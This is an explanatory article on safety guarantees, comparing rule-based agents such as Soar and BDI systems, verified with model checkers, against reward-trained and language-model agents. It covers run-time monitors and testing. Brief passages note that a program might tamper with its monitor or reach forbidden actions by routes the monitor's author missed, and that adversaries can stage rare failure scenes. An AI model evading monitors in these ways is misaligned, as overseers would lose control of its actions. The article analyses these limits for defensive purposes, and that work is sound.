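# Safety guarantees in symbolic cognitive architectures and in systems trained on learned rewards

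## Symbolic architectures and reward-trained systems

A symbolic cognitive architecture is a fixed design for an agent that stores beliefs, goals and rules as explicit symbols and chooses actions by matching the rules to the current situation. Engineers have used this approach to build robots, air-traffic software and simulated fighter pilots. Another approach is to specify a score and let a training process adjust the system until its behaviour earns a high one. Today's chatbots and coding agents are built this way. The difference matters for safety because an engineer can read a requirement such as "do not walk into people" in a symbolic system's rules, whereas in a trained system the requirement is part of the score that shaped the training.

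### One decision cycle

Many symbolic architectures use production rules, each of which pairs a condition with an action to take when the condition holds. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a thermostat example that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon gave in 1972. One rule turns the furnace on if the temperature is under 70 degrees and the furnace is off. Another turns it off if the temperature is over 72 and the furnace is on. A third stops between 70 and 72, and a fourth calls for repairs and turns on an electric heater below 32. The thermostat has no other rules, and anyone can read these four. But the rules alone do not determine what it does. At 20 degrees with the furnace off, two of them match, and neither specifies which goes first. An architecture supplies a procedure, the same for every task, that finds the matching rules and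 turns them into one decision.

Soar, which dates from the early 1980s and is still in use, is the standard example of a symbolic cognitive architecture. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) explains Soar's decision cycle partly through the example of a mobile robot that has to pick up an object.

The cycle starts with perception. Sensor data goes into working memory, a store of symbols for the robot's current situation, goals and intermediate conclusions. Soar then compares its rules with that store, and all matching rules fire in parallel. Some only draw conclusions, such as one that labels an object "close enough for pickup" when it is no more than eight inches away, so that other rules can test the label instead of the distance. Other rules propose options, called operators. For example, one proposes moving forward if the robot can see the object, is lined up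 with it, is still too far away and has a clear path. Evaluation rules then compare the proposals, marking one as better than another or as one to reject. When no further rules fire, a fixed decision procedure uses these marks to select a single operator. A final set of rules carries out the operator by writing a "move forward" command, which Soar sends to the motors, and the cycle begins again.

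Soar keeps a proposal only while the conditions behind it hold. If an obstacle comes within range, the rule that proposed moving forward stops matching and Soar withdraws the proposal. This lets the agent react quickly without a special mechanism for emergencies.

However, Soar's rule set can grow as it runs. When the marks don't settle which option to choose, Soar reaches what its designers call an impasse and opens a separate workspace to reason about it, for instance by simulating what each option would lead to. It then compiles the result into a new rule so that the same impasse need not arise again. This process is called chunking, and Sumers and colleagues liken it to a program updating its own source code. An engineer's review of every rule may therefore become incomplete as Soar adds new ones.

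Unlike Soar, ACT-R, the other long-lived architecture of this family, was designed above all to model human cognition, and it fires one rule per cycle, whereas Soar combines many rules to make one choice (Laird, 2022, *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*). A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is distinguished by its commitment to intentions. Once it adopts an intention, it keeps it until a stated condition for dropping it is met.

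*BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes the BDI cycle as a short loop in which the agent generates options from recent events, selects some, adds them to its intentions, executes a step, and drops any intentions it has achieved or now believes impossible. In the practical version, the options come from a library of plans that people write beforehand, each with a triggering event and a precondition. The paper also describes OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport, in which one agent worked out the landing sequence. The agent kept to that sequence until all the aircraft had landed or it no longer believed the next one could meet its assigned time. A change in the wind alone did not make it reconsider, since constant replanning would have used up time while the situation kept changing.

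### Policies, rewards and language-model agents

A reward-trained system has a policy rather than a readable list of rules. The policy is a function from what the agent observes to what it does, often written π(a | s), the probability of action a in situation s. Reinforcement learning fits this function by letting the agent act, giving it a numerical reward, and changing the policy to increase the total reward over time. The usual total is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Nobody tells the agent which action was correct, so it has to try actions to find out which ones lead to reward, and the reward may come many steps after the action that produced it. In a small problem the policy can be a table. In current systems it is a neural network with up to billions of parameters, adjustable numbers that are set by training rather than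 by an engineer.

In most trained networks, the reward is separate from the policy and is used only during training. After training, the policy alone determines what the system does, and it avoids what the reward penalised only to the extent that it learned to. Some designs also use predicted rewards to choose actions while the system is running. *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (Holtman, 2021) takes as its starting point a "pure reward maximizer", which lists the possible actions, predicts the reward of each with a model of the world, and performs the one with the highest predicted reward.

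A large language model is a network that assigns probabilities to the next word, or piece of a word, given the text so far. Developers train it first on enormous amounts of text and then on rewards, some of which come from a second model fitted to human preferences. On its own, it only takes in and produces text. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) explains how tool calling makes it an agent. The model writes text in a set format that names an action, such as running a command, and an ordinary program called the harness carries out the action within the permissions the user has granted. The harness also assembles the model's input and calls the model in a loop.

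*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes one harness phase by phase, and the phases resemble Soar's. The harness builds the context, calls the model, checks whether the output is a tool request or a final answer, collects the tool's result, compresses the context if it has grown too long, and repeats. The context serves as working memory. But the harness lacks the middle of Soar's cycle, in which rules propose options and readable preferences rank them. Instead, the model uses its parameters to choose an action from the context. It may write out some reasoning along the way, but its choice need not follow from that reasoning.

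The same harness also puts "behavioral rules", including safety constraints, into the standing instructions at the top of the context. These rules are as readable as anything in Soar, but Soar's decision procedure has to act on a mark that rejects an option, while the model receives a rule only as more input. Whether the rule prevents anything depends on how training has made the model respond to such instructions.

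### One patrol robot, built two ways

*Toward Constraint Compliant Goal Formulation and Planning* (Jones and Wray, 2024) describes a simulated robot that patrols a maritime warehouse laid out as a grid. The robot has to cover enough of the cells along the walls and return to its starting point within a set number of moves. Crates block the cells they stand in, and a cell with a barrel takes twice as long to cross. The robot should also follow a norm of courtesy and not enter a cell with a person in it.

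The agent runs in Soar and plans its route with A*, a standard search method that extends partial routes cell by cell, exploring the most promising first. Before extending a route into a cell, the search tests whether the move is legal. A wall fails this test, and Jones and Wray added a written rule that makes a cell containing a person fail too. The planner therefore never considers a route through a person, however many moves it would save.

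Suppose engineers train a policy for the same job. They might give it a bonus for a completed patrol, a penalty of 1 for every move, and a further penalty of c for entering a cell with a person in it. After thousands of simulated patrols, they have a network that steers the robot. Jones and Wray did not train such a policy, but they did build a second version of their planner that uses this kind of penalty, and the same arithmetic applies if we ignore the discount γ. In their smallest example, the total penalty is 4 for going around a person and 2 plus c for going straight on. If c is 1, going straight on has a penalty of 3, so the robot goes through the person's cell. If c is 3, the penalty is 5, and the robot goes around. If crates stretched the detour to 12 moves, c would have to exceed 10 to make the robot go around. A penalty that protects people in an open hall can therefore fail to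 protect them in a cramped one, even when the system works as designed.

Training adds a further problem that the planner with a penalty does not have, because the planner uses c every time it plans, while the trained policy is shaped by c only during training. If the simulated patrols seldom put a person beside a barrel in a narrow aisle, the network must extrapolate in that situation. A larger c would not have helped much, since a penalty affects what the network learns only in situations where the robot incurs it or comes near to doing so.

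In the rule version, the requirement is in a test that the program runs on every candidate step, and an engineer can point to it. In the trained version, the requirement is in the reward function during training, and whatever remains of it afterwards is spread across the parameters. Both versions assume that the robot has reliable information about which cells have people in them, which the simulation's grid provides automatically.

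Both symbolic and reward-driven systems can be built to forbid an action or to weigh it against other goals. Whether a requirement rules out an action or only penalizes it is a separate question from whether people wrote the requirement or training instilled it. Jones and Wray's two planners are both symbolic, yet one of them will walk through a person if the benefit outweighs the penalty. Holtman describes a "law-abiding" reward maximizer in which hand-written rules remove illegal actions before any scoring. An advertising system built this way cannot show a gambling advertisement to a minor, whatever the predicted profit. Holtman notes that companies routinely deploy such designs.

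### Why the pure types are end points

Few working systems are purely symbolic or purely trained on reward. Soar, for example, is a symbolic architecture that can also learn from reward. Some of its evaluation rules include a number for an operator's expected future reward, which Soar updates after the operator runs. Laird explains that these numbers affect a choice only when the other preferences do not settle it, so a programmer can include rules against collisions from the start and let Soar fine-tune its behavior through experience.

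Learned models have also begun to supply the rules. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses language models to write Soar rules from descriptions in ordinary language. *CogRec* (2025), a recommendation agent built on Soar, asks a language model for advice when it reaches an impasse, and chunking turns the answer into a permanent rule. The resulting system is symbolic in form, but its content comes in part from a trained model. Its rules are readable but may not have been checked. BDI agents have taken in learned parts as well. In *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, Agiollo and Omicini (2025) sort the existing work by the stage of the BDI cycle that the learned component serves. They object to an opposite trend, in which builders of language-model agents discard beliefs and intentions as unnecessary, because they think it makes the engineering worse.

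Language-model agents run inside ordinary code, called a harness, which can hold rules. Before a tool runs, the harness may check permissions, apply policy rules, validate the arguments or wait for a person's approval, according to *Code as Agent Harness* (2026). In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reports that the kernel of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is in large part an IF-THEN conditional with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. He concludes that the product is neurosymbolic, a hybrid of neural network and explicit rules.

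That seems right as a description of how the program is put together, but it doesn't show how much of the deciding the branches do. A harness can have hundreds of branches and still leave the model to choose the next command and write the code. The boundary between harness and model is also moving. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) observes that harnesses tend to get simpler as models improve, and that developers now train frontier models with particular harnesses in the loop, so the code around the model now helps shape the model itself.

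Sumers and colleagues attribute the decline of symbolic architectures to two limits: they worked only in domains that logical predicates could describe, and they needed many predefined rules. Language models ease both limits. Sumers and colleagues argue that a language model can be seen as a probabilistic production system, in which the "rule" rewrites a prompt X as X followed by a continuation Y, and the model assigns each possible Y a probability. However, people can no longer read the rules. They propose organising language agents with the memories, actions and decision loop of the Soar tradition.

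Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, looked for evidence that language agents actually descend from cognitive architectures. They compared ten historical architectures with eight general-purpose agent runtimes and forty-two specialised systems, mechanism by mechanism. Modern agents have much of the old machinery, including adaptive memory and recovery from failure, but often because their builders arrived at the same solution independently. The classifications are provisional, since no second coder has checked them. Fan and Lan also observe that the same label can cover very different things. A "planner" in a language agent may be a procedure that traverses a graph or a text generator. This matters for safety because a proof about the planner in a BDI agent does not carry over to a text generator that is also called a planner.

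The most capable AI systems of 2026 are learned, and no hand-written rule base comes close to their range. The practical questions are therefore what symbolic structure can add to a learned system and which of the system's decisions could be handled by explicit rules instead.

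## What a safety guarantee says

Suppose the engineers behind the warehouse patrol robot promise that it will never enter a cell with a person in it. A buyer would want to know what counts as entering, whether the promise covers the whole robot or only its route planner, what it takes for granted about the cameras and the floor, and whether "never" means in no possible case or just very rarely. A safety guarantee therefore has four parts: a specification of what must or must not happen, the system it covers, the assumptions about the environment, and the strength of the claim. Together they take the form

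*If assumptions A hold, then system M satisfies property P,*

where the strength qualifies "satisfies": in every case, with a stated probability, or on average.

### The four parts at work

In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) write the core of a safety guarantee as M ⊨ φ, meaning that φ, a specification in formal logic, is true of every possible run of the model M. The formula has no separate place for assumptions. They tend to end up inside M, because M usually models the program and a simplified version of its surroundings. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) object that even the people who built the model may not notice these assumptions, and they try to make them explicit.

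One example from Dennis and colleagues is a robot that searches a grid of nine squares for a person trapped in rubble and can detect the person only from the same square. Using a model checker, a program that examines every reachable state, they proved that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. This proof needed almost no assumptions about the world, because the checker tried every combination of perceptions the robot could receive. To prove that the robot would find the person, they had to add three assumptions: the robot believes it sees the human exactly when the two share a square, it believes it is in a given square exactly when it is there, and the human stays still. Without the last assumption the proof fails, because the robot and a moving person could miss each other forever.

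The specification can be wrong even when the proof is sound. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart-home agent that judged its actions by the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology. One of its conditions is that a bad consequence must not be the means to a good one. They gave "lights on" a value of −1, for the electricity, and "people are safe" a value of 10. In a fire at night, people could leave only if they could see, so switching on the lights became a bad means to a good end, and the agent ruled out the evacuation. The agent had applied the principle correctly, but Dennis and Fisher had not foreseen the result, and they suspect that many people asked to approve the rules would have missed it too. A proof provides what engineers call verification, a check that the system meets its specification, but not validation, a check that the specification describes the right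 product.

A guarantee's strength is easy to leave vague. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes contracts for language-model agents in which a component delivers its property with probability p if the environment meets the assumption. That probability needs a unit, such as per decision or per task. An agent that acts safely with probability 0.999 per decision has only about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 decisions without a failure, if its failures are independent. Probabilities also have to be combined across components. If three components each keep their contract with probability 0.99, all three keep it with probability at least 0.97, whether or not their failures are independent, because the chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of their individual chances, 0.03.

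An average is weaker still, since it can hide where the failures occur. If a fleet of 1,000 robots averages one failure per thousand decisions, each robot might fail occasionally, or one might fail at every decision while the other 999 never fail. The average is the same in both cases, but in the second, people who work near the faulty robot are in much more danger.

### Safety and liveness

In computer science, "safety" has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formalizes both, treating a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as the set of acceptable runs. A property P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into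 P, which means the bad thing happens at an identifiable point and nothing later can repair it. P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states can be continued into a run in P, so the good thing always remains possible.

"The robot never enters a person's cell" is a safety property, and "the robot eventually returns to its starting point" is a liveness property. Most real requirements mix the two. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property, in their sense, is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

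*Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) points out a consequence of this definition: "Code that does nothing satisfies every safety spec." A patrol robot that never leaves its starting point enters nobody's cell, hits no crates and breaks no speed limit, but it also does no patrolling. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses every request will never give dangerous instructions. A useless system can therefore meet a guarantee made up only of prohibitions, and a developer can often make such a guarantee easier to meet by making the system do less.

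Adding a deadline changes this. "The robot returns within ten minutes" is a safety property, because a run violates it at an identifiable moment, and a robot that stands still will violate it. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* points out that people usually want a deadline anyway, since "eventually" alone is not very useful. Inaction can also be the harm, as it was in the smart home. The rule "start evacuating within a minute of detecting a fire" would have caught that fault, but "never do anything forbidden" would not have.

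### Choices and outcomes

One of the rescue robot's two theorems is about what the robot will come to believe, and the other is about whether it finds anyone. Dennis and colleagues argue that for an agent that makes its own decisions, the crucial thing to verify is that it never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. In their notation, the requirement changes from □¬bad to □B¬bad, where □ means "at all future moments" and B means "the agent believes". The agent must always believe that nothing bad is the case, but it can believe this while something bad is happening.

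There are good reasons to guarantee only an agent's choices and not their effects. The agent has a finite number of choices, but their effects in the world are typically infinite in number and depend on weather, friction and other people. We also ask something similar of human pilots. They must follow the rules given what their instruments show, and we don't usually blame them if an instrument is wrong. Sometimes even a guarantee about the agent's beliefs can't be proved. Dennis and colleagues gave the search robot a partner that lifts rubble until its sensors report that the area is clear. They could not prove that the lifting robot would ever believe the human was free, because its sensors might never report that the area was clear. They could prove that, once told where the human was, the robot would eventually either intend to free them or believe they were already free.

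*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) gives the example of an inspector questioning a rover that patrols a store of radioactive waste. The inspector asks why it can't go to a certain waypoint. The rover runs the instruction through its decision procedure without moving, and replies that its map places the waypoint too close to a storage drum. This is useful evidence that the rover will not choose to break its rule against going too close to a drum. But if somebody has moved the drum since the map was made, the rover may still drive into it.

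Turning a guarantee about choices into one about outcomes requires assumptions about sensors, motors and the behaviour of everything else, along with grounds for believing those assumptions. The written rule in the patrol robot's planner needs them because it only keeps planned routes out of cells that the grid marks as occupied. A trained policy generally has no labelled store of beliefs for a checker to read, so a comparable claim about its choices must refer to its inputs and outputs instead.

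### Verifying beforehand and enforcing at run time

*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) describes how engineers can verify a design before anyone uses it, or let the system run and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Verifying the design beforehand covers every run of the model, including those that will never occur in practice. Its weakness is what Luckcuck calls the reality gap, the difference between the design-time model of the environment and the world the system meets. Run-time enforcement covers only the run in progress, but it checks the system's actual behaviour rather than a model.

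Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out what a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and halt the program. One of his examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor starts in the state "no file read", which permits every action, and moves to the state "file read" when the program reads a file. If the program then tries to send a message, which the second state doesn't permit, the monitor halts the program before the message goes out. Enforcing the rule doesn't require knowing why the program sends a message, so the method works as well on a neural network as on a list of rules. A shield, which blocks or replaces a learned policy's unsafe actions, relies on the same idea.

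Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties. In his example of a shop, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except deliver the service, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller may simply stop. Monitors that can also insert or suppress actions can enforce somewhat more. Some safety properties can't be enforced by any monitor. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds" is one, because a monitor can't stop time from passing.

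Enforcement assumes that the monitor can observe every relevant step and stop the program, and that the program cannot tamper with the monitor. The first assumption is hard to satisfy because a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and the rule protects only against those its author listed. Stopping the program must also be safe, which is a reasonable assumption for a program that reads files but much less so for one that controls an aircraft in flight.

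The two methods complement each other. In one case that Luckcuck describes, engineers used a model checker to verify that an autonomous vehicle always keeps a safe distance from other vehicles, given a model of its surroundings. While the vehicle drives, a monitor compares the real surroundings with that model, and if they differ, the vehicle stops safely. The monitor in effect checks that A still holds, so that the proof about M still applies.

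### What a clean test record supports

When nobody can prove a property, the usual substitute is to run the system many times and count the failures. If there are none, statisticians use the rule of three to bound the failure rate. Suppose each trial fails independently with probability p. The chance of no failures in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper bound at 95% confidence, which is close to 3/n when p is small. So 3,000 independent trials without a failure support a failure rate below about 0.1%.

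This is an upper bound, and the true rate may be far lower. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the expected number of failures in deployment as the number of queries times the failure probability. At a million decisions a day, a rate of 0.1% means 1,000 failures a day, and the clean test record doesn't rule that out. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three million trials without a failure. A proof that covers every case rules out all such failures, provided its assumptions hold.

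Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, show how little a test with no failures can establish. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to write code that compares secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. The original and retrained models typically produced no failures in 2,000 runs each, so these runs could not show whether the training had helped. Showing that it had took a few hundred thousand runs. They also cite an evaluation of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that found no cases of one kind of misconduct in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, that result supports a rate below about 0.11%.

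Reichherzer and colleagues also offer a method that needs less testing. They shift the model in the opposite direction from its safety training until failures become common, measure the failure rate there, and extrapolate to the deployed model. Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The method also assumes that the trend continues into the range where failures are rare, and any guarantee based on it should include that assumption.

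The count also depends on noticing failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises that when a drug is reported to have had no serious adverse effects, readers should ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for them. If a grader misses half of all failures, 3,000 trials with no recorded failures support a ceiling on the failure rate of about 0.2% rather than 0.1%. The ceiling also depends on the trials being independent, and *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) notes that a language model's outputs are not always independent. If the 3,000 trials are ten attempts at each of 300 prompts, and failure depends mostly on the prompt, the evidence is closer to that from 300 independent trials, which would support a ceiling of 1%.

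Above all, the bound applies only to situations sampled the same way as those in the test. Suppose the patrol robot fails half the time when a person stands beside a barrel in a narrow aisle, and never otherwise. If one simulated trial in 10,000 contains that scene, 3,000 trials will show no failures about 86% of the time. If the same robot moves to a cramped warehouse where the scene makes up one decision in 50, its failure rate is 1%, ten times the bound. An adversary who discovers the scene can stage it every time and raise the failure rate to 50%. A proof that covers all inputs rules out this attack, but an adversary may instead violate one of the proof's assumptions, for instance by covering a camera.

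### Questions to put to a guarantee

- What exactly does the specification require, and who checked that it matches what people want?
- Could a system that does nothing meet it?
- Which system does the claim cover: the whole product, one component, or a model of it? Which version?
- What must be true of the environment, and does anyone check this while the system is running?
- Does the claim hold in every case, with a probability (per decision, per task or per year), or on average (over which cases)?
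- Is it about what the agent chooses given its beliefs, or about what happens in the world?
- Did someone establish it beforehand, or does a monitor enforce it at run time? If a monitor does, what can it fail to see, and is stopping safe?
- If it rests on tests, how many independent trials were there, how reliably did the testers detect failures, and who chooses the inputs in deployment?

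## What can be proved about a symbolic agent

Every Soar program selects its next operator by the same procedure, so a Soar agent has one safety guarantee before anyone writes rules for its task. To prove more about what the agent will do in a particular job, engineers must also examine its rules, usually with a model checker.

### How Soar chooses an operator

According to the manual for Soar, the decision procedure gets from the marks on the proposed operators, called preferences, to a single operator in eight steps:

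1. **Require.** If exactly one operator has a "require" mark, and it has no "prohibit" mark, Soar selects it at once.
2. **Acceptable.** Otherwise, Soar collects every operator that has an "acceptable" mark.
3. **Prohibit.** Soar removes the candidates that have a "prohibit" mark.
4. **Reject.** It removes the candidates that have a "reject" mark.
5. **Better and worse.** It removes any candidate that is worse than another candidate.
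6. **Best.** If some candidates have a "best" mark, it removes the others.
7. **Worst.** It removes candidates with a "worst" mark, unless they all have one.
8. **Indifferent.** If the marks make the remaining candidates interchangeable, Soar picks one at random or according to numerical values, which it may have learned from reward.

If only one candidate is left after any of steps 4 to 7, Soar selects it and skips the remaining steps.

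Suppose the patrol robot has learned a value of 1,000 for cutting through an aisle and 2 for going around, and a rule prohibits the aisle because a person is standing in it. Soar discards the aisle in step 3 and compares numbers only in step 8, so no learned value can change the result. If the aisle was the only candidate, Soar opens a substate to look for another option.

Rules can also contradict each other. One rule might require the agent to take the aisle because the battery is nearly flat and the charger is at the far end, while another prohibits it because of the person. Soar then selects nothing and enters a "constraint-failure impasse", which further preferences can't resolve. The impasse ends when either the requirement or the prohibition is removed, perhaps because the person walks away or because reasoning in the substate changes a fact that one of the rules depends on. Engineers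 should check for the second case, because the agent's own reasoning could remove the prohibition and leave the requirement.

An engineer who wants a hard constraint has to use "prohibit" rather than "reject", because Soar can still select a rejected operator if some rule requires it. Soar selects a required operator in step 1 and never reaches step 4, where it would remove rejected operators.

Soar is therefore guaranteed never to select an operator that has a "prohibit" mark. But the rule adds no mark if the camera misses the person. Each mark also applies to only one operator, so a second operator that leads into the same aisle needs its own. If a prohibition arrives after Soar has selected an operator, the selection is cancelled, but any changes the operator has already made to working memory remain, and these can include a motor command.

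### Exploring every run of a BDI program

Dennis and colleagues used Agent Java Pathfinder (AJPF), a model checker for BDI agents, for the rescue robot's proofs and to check a cruise-control agent for a car. One of the cruise-control agent's plans is to brake when it stops believing that the car is a safe distance from the one in front, unless the driver is already braking.

The engineers begin by listing every input the agent can receive from outside. The cruise-control agent has four, each either present or absent: the distance is safe, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is accelerating, and the driver is braking. The engineers then write a substitute for the outside world that supplies one of the 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations of these inputs at random.

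AJPF runs the agent inside a modified Java virtual machine that can save the state of a program and return to it. Each time the substitute world makes a random choice, the virtual machine saves the state, tries one combination and lets the agent continue. When that run ends, or reaches a state that AJPF has already examined, AJPF goes back to the latest choice and tries another combination. It stops when it has tried every choice or finds a run that violates the property. Because AJPF runs the agent's real program, engineers don't have to build a separate model that might not match it.

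The properties are formulas about the agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and actions over time. For the cruise control, Dennis and colleagues proved

□(A accelerate → B safe),

with □ for "always" and B for "believes", as before, and A for an action that the agent has just performed. A belief here is only an entry in the agent's belief store, or something that follows from the entries. The formula therefore means that the car never accelerates unless the agent has "safe" among its beliefs.

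Loos and colleagues separately proved that cars on the road don't collide if they accelerate only when their distance is safe according to a formula based on speeds, braking power and reaction time. Dennis and colleagues added goals, such as driving at the speed limit, to a controller that follows this rule. They proved that pursuing these goals never makes the agent break the rule. Together, the proofs rule out collisions only if the car correctly calculates whether the distance is safe.

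Dennis and colleagues point out that a faulty sensor could report even an absurd-looking combination among the 16, such as a driver braking and accelerating at once. Checking strange combinations also exposed problems in a satellite controller that they had already tested in simulation and on physical hardware. The model checker found cases that the tests had missed, including one in which the controller had already aborted a manoeuvre when it received a report of a broken thruster. Dennis and colleagues added plans to handle these cases.

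In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues applied the same tool to an agent that flies an unmanned aircraft. They checked 23 properties drawn from the Rules of the Air and from interviews with experts. Some translate easily into beliefs. For example, the agent never believes it is taxiing unless it believes it has clearance to taxi. Others lose detail in translation, such as the rule that two aircraft approaching head-on must each turn right. The formal version requires only that if the agent believes there is an intruder, it will eventually believe that it has entered its "emergency avoid" phase. This sets no deadline, and it leaves the turn itself to the route planner, which Webster and colleagues assume works. They therefore built a second, more physical model of the airspace for a rule that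 requires 500 feet of separation, and proved that the agent keeps that distance from an intruder within the model.

### A robot that predicts consequences

The agents described so far follow rules about their own actions. Winfield, Blum and Liu built a robot that must also act when somebody else is in danger. Its "consequence engine" intercepts the robot's choice of action, simulates each available action and compares the results for everyone involved. They suggested scoring each result 0 for an actor who stays safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into a hole. If all actions are equally safe for the human, the robot chooses among those that are safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action safest for the human, even if that means colliding with them to stop them falling.

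Tests of the design used small wheeled robots, with other robots playing the humans. The robot never fell into the hole, and it diverted a single "human" every time. With two, it rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. The result depended on noise and on which "human" moved first, since the robot often didn't have time to reach both.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the engine so that AJPF could check it. The physical robot had used a weighted sum of scores, whereas the new version filters actions for one type of actor at a time, in order of priority. For a type h, let S(a) be the total severity of the outcomes that the simulation predicts for h if the robot does a. The filter keeps an action a only if

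S(a) ≤ S(a′) for every other action a′.

The engine applies the filter for humans first, then the filter for the robot to the remaining actions. Suppose driving to the goal lets a person fall, which scores 10 for humans and 0 for the robot, while intercepting them causes a minor collision, which scores 4 for each. Only the interception passes the human filter, so the engine never compares the two actions' scores for the robot. If several actions pass both filters, the robot takes the one that brings it closest to its goal.

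AJPF needs a finite number of states, so Dennis and colleagues replaced the laboratory floor with a five-by-five grid. The hole was in the centre, and the robot and two humans started along one side. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

They proved that the robot always reaches its goal. They could not prove that the humans never fall into the hole, because this was false. In some situations the hole lay between the robot and a human, and the robot could not reach the human in a straight line without falling in itself. They then proved a weaker property for both humans. If the robot believes that a given human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that this human has fallen into the hole.

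This theorem can hold even if a person falls in most of the time. When Dennis and colleagues exported the same program to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, they found that the first human never fell and the second fell with probability 0.71875. The difference comes from the robot's first move. Nobody is in danger yet, so the robot goes to the far corner, the safe square closest to its goal. If the second human then approaches the hole, the hole blocks the robot's way, and the theorem doesn't apply because there is no safe path.

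Dennis and colleagues had not necessarily expected to prove the property for both humans, since the robot could save only one if both walked towards the hole at once. But whenever this happened, the hole was between the robot and the second human, so the theorem's conditions were not met. The outcome would have been different if the robot had chosen at random among equally good first moves, because the engine simulates only one action ahead and can't detect that a harmless move now will leave it with only bad options later.

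The probabilities from the grid also can't replace the physical trials, because the simulated robot crosses the whole board in one step and the simulated humans move differently from the wheeled robots. Both sets of figures depend on their setting much more than the theorem about the engine's priorities does.

Dennis and colleagues checked the engine alone to get a result that did not depend on the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four possible outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision, or the robot in a collision. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 16⁴ = 65,536 for all four. They proved that if the engine selects an action predicted to leave a human in the hole, every other action is also predicted to do so. This shows that the engine applies its priorities correctly to any predictions it receives, but not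 that the predictions are right.

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues later put a BDI version on a humanoid robot, with Asimov's laws as its rules (*On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*). For the law of obedience, for example, they proved that the robot chooses a task that leaves it further from where a human has told it to go only if the alternative would put the human in more danger. In the physical demonstrations, the robot intercepted a second robot playing a human heading for danger. It sometimes arrived from the side instead of in front because its simulator's estimates of travel times were wrong, but it could recover because it replanned about once a second.

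### Choosing the least unethical plan

Unlike the consequence engine, which screens every action, ETHAN, an agent for unmanned aircraft, uses its ethical policy only when its normal plans run out. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues describe an early version in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, assuming that engineers have already verified the normal plans against the Rules of the Air. If no plan applies, or the agent has tried one without success, it requests new ones from an external planner. The planner labels each new plan with the ethical concerns it might violate, and the agent ranks the plans by those labels.

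In one scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up on a runway. The policy ranks four concerns from least to most serious: damaging the aircraft itself (1), hitting airport equipment (2), hitting a person (3) and hitting a manned aircraft (4). The planner offers three routes:

| Route | Concerns at risk | Most serious |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left, over the runway lights | own aircraft, airport equipment | 2 |
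| Turn right, towards a member of staff | own aircraft, a person | 3 |
| Continue straight, towards a taxiing plane | a manned aircraft | 4 |

The agent compares the most serious concern that each plan violates and turns left. If two plans tied on the most serious concern, it would compare how many concerns each violated at that rank, and then compare the lower ranks.

*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) proved that the agent executes the most ethical plan available, "to the best of its beliefs". *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) restates this result, saying that if the agent selects a plan that violates an ethical principle, all its other plans are worse.

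This guarantee covers only the comparison between plans. It doesn't limit how bad the chosen plan may be, and if the planner returns a single plan, the guarantee holds whatever that plan is. It also depends on the labels being correct. In the early version, they were correct by construction because the authors wrote a stand-in planner for each scenario by hand. The labels also don't distinguish degrees of risk. A route with a one-in-a-million risk of hitting a person gets the same label as one that will certainly hit them, and the agent would hit any amount of airport equipment to avoid either.

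A proof that an agent obeys its policy won't catch mistakes the policy itself can contain. In the program listing for the brake failure, the four ranks are in the opposite order to those in the text, with 4 for damaging the agent's own aircraft and 1 for hitting a manned aircraft. This is presumably an error in the printed listing, since the agent did turn left. But an agent that applied the paper's definition to those numbers would continue straight into the manned aircraft, and the proof would still succeed.

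### Proving that an action is permissible

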